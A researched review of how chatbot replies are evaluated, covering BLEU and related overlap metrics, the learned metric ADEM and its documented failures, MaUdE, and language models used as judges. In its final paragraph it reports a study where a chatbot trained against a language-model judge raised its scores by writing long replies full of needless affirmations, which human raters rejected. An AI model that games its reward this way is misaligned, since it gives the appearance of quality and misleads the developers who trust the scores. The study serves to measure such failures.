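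The researchers ran two further tests on the Twitter data to see what else affected the scores. In the first, they removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). This lowered BLEU-2's Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.20, which suggests that some of the original correlation came from matches that had little to do with meaning. In the second, they divided the replies by how much their length differed from that of the reference. Replies close to the reference in length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, and the others 0.042. People rated the two sets almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

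One example shows how the embedding-based metrics can fail. A Twitter user says she has never felt sadder, and when a friend asks why, she warns that it is a long story. The real reply says that the writer has all day to listen. The proposed reply is "i know, i'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. The volunteers rated it poorly, but it scored highly on the embedding-based metrics, probably because both replies repeat "i" and because "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", which appears in the real reply.

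These metrics had nevertheless seemed to rank models well. On Ubuntu, the Dual Encoder had an embedding average score of 0.650, HRED 0.580, the better of two TF-IDF methods 0.571 and a plain LSTM 0.130, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Liu and colleagues used these scores to warn against treating such gaps as real differences in quality, since the same metric had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. But the volunteers never rated the LSTM's replies, so the study doesn't show whether the largest gap was misleading.

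### What 100 replies can establish

The study has only 100 replies per dataset, so the 95% interval for a correlation near zero is roughly plus or minus 0.2 (1.96/√(n − 3)). BLEU-4's correlation of 0.12 on Ubuntu is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.08 to 0.31, and BLEU-2's 0.36 on Twitter with one from 0.17 to 0.52. Both are far below the agreement between the two groups of raters, so the data strongly support the finding that the metrics are poor substitutes for people. The evidence is weaker that the metrics don't correlate with human judgement at all on Ubuntu, or that the two datasets differ. For example, greedy matching's 0.21 on Twitter and 0.05 on Ubuntu could easily differ by chance.

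The true intervals are probably wider still, because this calculation treats the replies as independent when each group of five shares a context and a reference. Pooling all the contexts may also understate how well a metric ranks replies, because some references are easier to match than others. A metric could rank the five replies to every context correctly and still have a low correlation over all 100.

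A more basic objection is that BLEU's inventors designed it for whole test sets, not single replies. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) note that even in translation, metrics judge individual sentences poorly, and that an earlier study by Philipp Koehn found BLEU unreliable on test sets of fewer than 600 sentences. Yet when researchers compare whole translation systems, the best metrics correlate above 0.95 with human judgement. Errors on single sentences can cancel out in an average, and researchers usually want to compare systems rather than single replies.

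This is a good objection, but averaging only removes random errors. The length test suggests that BLEU also has a systematic bias. If a model consistently writes shorter replies than people do, BLEU will tend to score it lower on a test set of any size, even if human judges wouldn't.

The main evidence about larger units in dialogue comes from Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*. They took 2,114 Twitter conversations and searched a collection of 29 million exchanges for up to 15 additional replies to each. Five crowd workers rated every reply, and the team converted the ratings to weights between −1 and 1. Their metric, ΔBLEU (or deltaBLEU), rewards matches with good references and penalizes matches with bad ones:

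p_n = Σ_g max_j [w_j · min(c(g), r_j(g))] / Σ_g max_j [w_j · c(g)]

The weight of reference j is w_j, and the maximum in the numerator covers only the references that contain g. Suppose the references for the server question are "just restart the server" with a weight of 1, "try rebooting it" with 0.9 and "never restart the server" with −0.8. Ordinary BLEU-2 would give any of the three a perfect score as a chatbot's reply. With ΔBLEU, "try rebooting it" scores 0.9. "Never restart the server" scores about 0.47, because "never" and "never restart" occur only in the bad reference and lower the score, while the other matches still raise it.

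To test the metric, Galley and colleagues compared pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies. They measured how well the difference in metric scores tracked the difference in human ratings.

| Metric, on blocks of 100 replies | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2, one reference | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| BLEU-2, all references | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.39 |
| BLEU-2, references with weights of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.42 |
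| ΔBLEU, all references | 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.55 |

On single replies, ΔBLEU's correlation was only about 0.1, so the size of the unit matters. Gao, Galley and Li cite the rise from 0.1 to nearly 0.5 as evidence for their objection, but the higher figure depends on rated references as well as larger blocks. With a single reference, which is what most dialogue researchers have, BLEU reached only 0.26. Five of the seven systems in this experiment were versions of the same translation program, and BLEU might do better at telling apart very different systems. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2021) points out that ΔBLEU becomes impractical as the number of contexts grows, because each one needs its own set of rated replies.

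In 2017 Lowe and other researchers from the original study found that every utterance in their data still began with a speaker marker, left over from preparing the text for HRED. The markers were unrelated to the tweets' content but could form matching word pairs. After the researchers removed them, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation on the Twitter replies fell from 0.36 to 0.065, BLEU-4's fell to 0.14 and ROUGE's to −0.08. None of the word-overlap correlations remained significant. The best result in the 2016 study had come largely from a formatting error, so the correction strengthened the study's case against word overlap.

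The same paper reports a much larger test, on 4,104 Twitter replies whose ratings the group had collected to train ADEM, its learned metric. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.04 for BLEU-2, 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.06 for ROUGE and 0.02 for METEOR. With this many replies, the margin of error is about 0.03, so it is close to settled that these scores correlate at best weakly with human ratings of single Twitter replies.

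Lowe and colleagues also tested the metrics on whole systems. They compared average scores across four sources of replies and found correlations with human ratings of 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. They concluded that word-overlap metrics were useless for evaluating dialogue, but a correlation over four points can take almost any value by chance. Gao, Galley and Li observed in 2018 that nobody had yet done a large system-level study for dialogue like those for translation.

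### What the authors recommended, and what researchers did

Liu and colleagues urged researchers to move away from these metrics and to check any metric against human ratings before relying on it for a new task. If researchers still used BLEU, they recommended BLEU-2 over versions that match longer word sequences. They thought BLEU might work better for the last step of a slot-filling system, where the system puts its decision into words, because that step is closer to translation. They wanted evidence for this too.

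They had more hope for metrics that compare vectors for whole sentences, because word overlap would need too many references to cover all the reasonable replies. They also suggested metrics that take the context into account, such as a model trained to tell human replies from machine ones or to predict human ratings. But they conceded that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to produce them. If so, researchers would always need human evaluation alongside rough automatic scores.

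Dialogue researchers still use word-overlap metrics despite the criticism. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About a quarter of the papers dealt with dialogue, and these reported BLEU more often than any other automatic metric. The team attributes this to habit and to older datasets with a single reference, which make overlap quick to calculate, and recommends keeping such metrics only as secondary baselines. Across all types of text generation, however, 46% of the 2025 papers used a language model as a judge and 43% used human evaluation.

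Some dialogue research has continued to rely heavily on overlap metrics. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 system that looks up stories to give a chatbot's character more background. Its creators had used overlap metrics both to train it and to show that it beat a simpler model. Zhang and Traum found that the original code dropped parts of the conversations. After they retrained both models on complete conversations, LAPDOG scored lower on BLEU than the simpler model. Two human raters also gave it a lower average, 2.45 out of 5 against 2.83, though this difference was not significant. The raters' scores had average correlations of 0.15 and 0.02 with BLEU and 0.44 with each other, but with only 20 dialogues, this is weak evidence by itself.

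Reiter notes that language models can now write better than people in some cases, so it makes little sense to score such text by its similarity to what a person wrote.

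## ADEM and the attempt to learn a metric from human ratings

Liu and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a model might learn to predict human ratings. The following year, Lowe and colleagues in the Montreal group tried this with a metric they called ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model). They assumed that a good chatbot is one whose replies people rate as appropriate. This leaves out whether a conversation is engaging, but they thought it was adequate for the time being because chatbots still gave so many inappropriate replies.

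### How ADEM scores a reply

The group first needed rated replies of widely varying quality. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote about 2,000 new replies to Twitter conversations, and the group added about 1,000 each from TF-IDF retrieval, the Dual Encoder and HRED. Workers then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The dataset has 4,104 rated replies to 1,026 contexts. Each reply has only one rating, because the group chose to spend its budget on more replies. Every worker also rated the same five contexts as a check, and the median kappa between workers was 0.63 after the group dropped unreliable raters.

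The group also asked workers to rate other qualities, but kept only the overall rating. Workers agreed poorly on how informative a reply was (a kappa of 0.31), and their ratings of how well it stuck to the topic largely duplicated the overall rating (a correlation of 0.72).

ADEM takes three inputs: the context, the reference response and the reply to be scored. An encoder turns each into a vector of 2,000 numbers, and a standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces these to 50. The encoder comes from VHRED, which the group had already trained to continue Twitter conversations. ADEM then computes

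score(c, r, r̂) = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

Here c, r and r̂ are the vectors for the context, the reference response and the reply, and M and N are learned square matrices. The first term measures how well the reply fits the context, much as the Dual Encoder does, and the second measures how well it matches the reference. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range 1 to 5.

Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared error:

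L = Σ_i [score(c_i, r_i, r̂_i) − human_i]² + γ‖θ‖

Here human_i is the human rating of reply i, and θ stands for all the numbers in M and N. The last term penalizes large values in θ, with a strength set by γ. This helps prevent overfitting, since M and N contain 5,000 numbers and the group had only 2,872 ratings to train them on. The group did not use the ratings to train the encoder.

Raters tended to prefer short replies, probably because these are often generic. Length and rating had a correlation of magnitude 0.27, so a metric could do fairly well by rewarding brevity. To prevent this, the group sorted the training examples by rating and length, then repeated some of them so that length would no longer predict the rating.

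Lowe and colleagues warned that ADEM would still favour generic replies, because people do. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) describes how the researchers lowered the scores of generic replies in the ratings used for the Montreal Alexa Prize bot before training.

### Test results

The group tested ADEM on 616 replies to contexts that it had not seen in training.

| Metric | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
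|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.120 |
| ROUGE | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| ADEM, reference only | 0.352 | 0.360 |
| ADEM, context only | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| ADEM | 0.428 | 0.436 |

ADEM's Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 0.436, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.50, so its lead over word-overlap metrics is not due to chance. ADEM still explains only about 19% of the variation in the ratings (0.436²). Some of the rest is noise that no metric could predict, because each rating comes from a single person. The version that ignored the reference response did nearly as well as the full one.

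Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the four sources of replies and compared them with the average human ratings. The correlation was 0.954 for ADEM (p = 0.046) and 0.31 for BLEU-2. Because there were only four data points, an approximate 95% confidence interval for ADEM's correlation runs from about −0.1 to nearly 1. ADEM had also been trained on replies from the same four sources, so this test doesn't show whether it could rank new systems.

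Researchers would mostly want to use a metric on new systems, so the group also trained ADEM on three of the four sources at a time and tested it on replies from the one left out.

| Source left out of training | Pearson correlation on its replies | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.196 | 0.015 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.027 | 0.736 |
| HRED | 0.148 | 0.070 |
| Human writers | 0.148 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.130 | |

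"Towards an Automatic Turing Test" concludes that ADEM generalized to every source except the Dual Encoder. This is generous, since only the TF-IDF figure and the Spearman correlation for human writers (0.216) are statistically significant. The paper also points out that on the full test set, ADEM did almost as well after losing one source as after losing a random quarter of its training data, with average correlations of 0.369 and 0.384. But about three quarters of the full test set came from sources still in the training data.

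The drop from 0.436 to 0.130 probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar systems. Some of the original correlation may have come from telling good sources from bad ones, which can't help when all the replies share a source. The experiment has no matching figure for a model trained on all four sources, so we don't know how much this contributed to the drop. A correlation of 0.130 is about the same as BLEU-2's on the full test set.

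### Reversed replies and stock phrases

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the metric on another collection of Twitter conversations, in which every real reply had an average human rating of at least 4. They first scored each real reply using that same reply as the reference. A good metric should give a score close to 5 in this case, but ADEM averaged 2.75. They then altered or replaced the reply.

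| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 2.75 | – |
| Real reply, words reversed | 2.75 | 48.7% |
| Real reply, words jumbled | 2.73 | 47.0% |
| Context repeated as the reply | 3.03 | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.9% |

ADEM's scores were tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of only 0.34 for the real replies. Lowe and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and attributed it to the squared error, which heavily penalizes extreme predictions. Clustering alone would not stop ADEM from ranking replies correctly, but the order of the scores is a more serious problem. Reversing the words in a reply was about as likely to raise its score as to lower it, and a single stock phrase scored higher than most of the real replies.

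Sai and colleagues traced some of the trouble to the formula. For a given context and reference, everything in it is constant except r̂, so it simplifies to

score = aᵀr̂ − b, with aᵀ = (cᵀM + rᵀN)/β and b = α/β

The score is therefore linear in the reply vector. If a third reply's vector lies on the line between two others, so that r̂₃ = (1 − t)r̂₁ + t r̂₂ for some t between 0 and 1, its score must lie between theirs:

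s₃ = (1 − t)s₁ + t s₂

This is a problem because a conversation can have very different good replies. Suppose someone proposes seeing a film, and ADEM gives 4.5 both to a reply that accepts and to one that mentions unfinished homework. Any reply whose vector falls between those two must also score 4.5, even if it is nonsense. Sai and colleagues suggested that a nonlinear score might work better. A better encoder could also help by keeping bad replies out of the space between good ones, but VHRED's encoder was trained for a different task, predicting the next utterance.

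They also blamed the formula for the clustering, arguing that multiplying vectors in this way draws them closer together during training. That is less convincing, because the encoder was already fixed when ADEM's training began.

The team then searched for bad replies with high scores. They worked backwards from the score to find a vector that would score between 4.6 and 4.9, and looked for similar vectors among 470,000 customer-service tweets. The best matches averaged 3.62, and checking every tweet raised the average to 3.93. Human annotators gave ADEM's top choices an average of 1.9. In one conversation, a person was getting over a cold. The real reply, a wish that it would clear up soon, scored 2.9, while a tweet about where to get "an autographed one" scored 3.9.

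### Lowe's retrospective

Lowe had heard similar complaints from other researchers, who told him that ADEM worked poorly on their data. A student also emailed him the results of a small test with 84 handmade examples. ADEM gave short replies an average score of 3.5, whether or not they were relevant. Long relevant replies averaged 3.1, the same as the true replies, and gibberish averaged 2.9.

In 2019 Lowe described the ADEM paper's flaws on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own work, and took full responsibility for them. Most importantly, he disclosed an unpublished experiment in which the group had tried ADEM on the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation with human judgement. They had expected this for Ubuntu but not for Twitter, and attributed it to differences in data collection, such as using students instead of crowd workers as raters. Lowe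 wrote that the result should have been a red flag and that the paper should have mentioned it.

That result is probably more damaging than the tests with odd replies. The 2016 Twitter replies came largely from the same sources as ADEM's training data, so the metric failed on material very similar to what it was trained on. The sample was only 100 replies, but that is enough to make a true correlation of 0.436 unlikely.

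Lowe also disclosed that he had cherry-picked the main table of examples, choosing two contexts where the scores made sense and one where they didn't. He had avoided scores between 2 and 3, although these were the most common. The appendix does have randomly chosen failures. In one, the reply "king james" to a conversation about college relationships got 1 from a human rater and 5 from ADEM, after rescaling. The group also couldn't release the ratings, because McGill's ethics board required them to tell the workers that the data would be public, and they had forgotten to.

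He attributed the poor generalization to the small dataset and to human replies that were too short, because badly paid workers had written as little as the task allowed. Repeating some examples to balance the lengths had probably not fully fixed this. In the original paper, training on all the ratings instead of half raised the correlation only from 0.391 to 0.395, which is some evidence against size as an explanation, at least for data of the same kind. More varied data would probably have helped more than additional ratings of the same four sources.

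The paper had won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, but as far as Lowe knew, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system. On his website, Lowe advises against doing so. He still thought the direction was promising and expected that larger, better datasets could make such a metric work. Ideally, these datasets would cover many dialogue models and include several human reference responses for each context.

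The experience led him to start the Retrospectives project. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, he described "paper debt" as everything a paper's authors know about their work but its readers don't. He had considered writing a personal blog post about ADEM, but Pineau and others persuaded him to attempt something bigger. A workshop followed in December 2019, and NeurIPS's *Retrospectives* page lists Pineau and Bengio among the organizers.

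### Scoring without a reference

ADEM needs human ratings for training and a reference response for every reply it scores. A live conversation has no reference, because nobody has recorded what a person would have said at that point. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020), Sinha, Parthasarathi, Lowe, Pineau and colleagues introduced MaUdE, a metric that needs neither human ratings nor reference responses.

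The method resembles next-utterance classification. MaUdE gives each reply a score s between 0 and 1, and training pushes true replies towards 1 and false ones towards 0:

L = −log s(c, r) − E[log(1 − s(c, r̂))]

In this formula, r is the true reply, r̂ is a false one and E is the average over false replies. (The printed version has −s in place of 1 − s, which must be a mistake, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.) Some false replies come from other conversations or from a simple generative model. Others are true replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated, which should train the metric to detect the kind of damage that ADEM missed. DistilBERT, a small transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, encodes each utterance, and an RNN combines the utterances, much as in HRED.

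Shuffling the words of a true reply lowered its score by 0.726 on average. Replacing the reply with a random one from another conversation lowered the score by only 0.287, although training had included both kinds of error.

The team took its human ratings from an existing study of 28 chatbot configurations, so that it could not design the survey to suit its own metric. MaUdE's average Spearman correlation over eight qualities was 0.244, compared with 0.230 for a version without the RNN and 0.199 for an earlier metric, RUBER. The average depends heavily on one quality, how inquisitive the chatbot was, for which MaUdE reached 0.728. Without that quality, MaUdE's average falls to 0.17, no better than that of the version without the RNN. The correlation was 0.208 for making sense and slightly negative for avoiding repetition.

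### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to score replies. They give it the conversation and instructions, such as to rate a reply's relevance from 1 to 5. This requires no reference reply and no training on human ratings, although researchers still need human ratings to check the scores.

Recent studies show moderate to good agreement between the judge and human annotators on fairly concrete questions. In *ToolTurns*, the kappa was 0.68 for whether an assistant had completed its task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of programming assistants, reports 0.70 for how natural a dialogue was and 0.51 for how coherent it was. When human ratings showed a significant difference in coherence between two systems, the judge ranked them in the same order as the humans 84.3% of the time. As with translation metrics, a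 judge that is unreliable on single dialogues can still be useful for comparing systems. Zhang and Traum found very high correlations between ratings by language models and by people in their small study of personalized chatbots.

Language models do worse at judging subtler qualities. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had professional annotators look for problems in 600 simulated conversations in six languages, then gave the same task to models including GPT-5 and o3. The models came close to human performance at spotting false statements and repetition. Even the best model scored below 0.4 on F1 at spotting a lack of empathy or common sense. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real problems a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

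Small models do even worse. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry, the organizers' own baseline, had a Spearman correlation of 0.377 with students' ratings of overall quality. Its average correlation over ten qualities was 0.168 with negative correlations counted as positive, and only 0.12 with their signs kept. All the entries favoured the chatbot Mistral, which the students had ranked much lower.

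Older metrics can still compete with language-model judges in some settings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired script writers to write conversations and had language models propose alternatives to individual turns. Five people rated how closely each alternative matched the content of the original. The judges' correlations with these ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, against 0.34 for a version of ROUGE and 0.58 for an embedding-based metric. This comparison favours the older metrics, because people rated similarity to a reference and the team describes its judges as reference-free. On another dataset, Topical-Chat, the best judge reached 0.57 and the embedding-based metric 0.40.

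Human disagreement accounts for some of the judges' errors. When all five raters agreed, a judge using a five-point scale matched them 63% of the time. When only two agreed, it matched their rating 34% of the time.

ADEM favoured short replies, but language models used as judges tend to favour long ones. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, puts this bias at 17.3% for language models and 12.9% for people, so the models' bias may be an exaggerated human preference. Instructions can partly correct it. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), researchers instructed two language models to ignore length when judging simulated interviews. The models then slightly preferred shorter interviews but still favoured longer individual utterances.

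Lowe had wondered in his retrospective whether neural metrics would favour neural chatbots. There is some evidence of a related bias. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that language models tend to prefer their own replies. The order of the options or citations of authoritative sources may also sway them.

Such biases matter more when researchers use a judge's scores to train a chatbot, as Sinha and colleagues had proposed doing with MaUdE. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to write the next line of everyday conversations and rewarded it when a judge, another copy of the same model, rated its reply as similar to the real one. The judge's scores rose steadily. Two people then compared the replies with the real ones without knowing which were which. The model had won 36.5% of these comparisons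 before training, but the versions trained with the judge won none. A version trained directly on real replies won 47.25%. The judge had rewarded long replies full of needless affirmations and tangential details.
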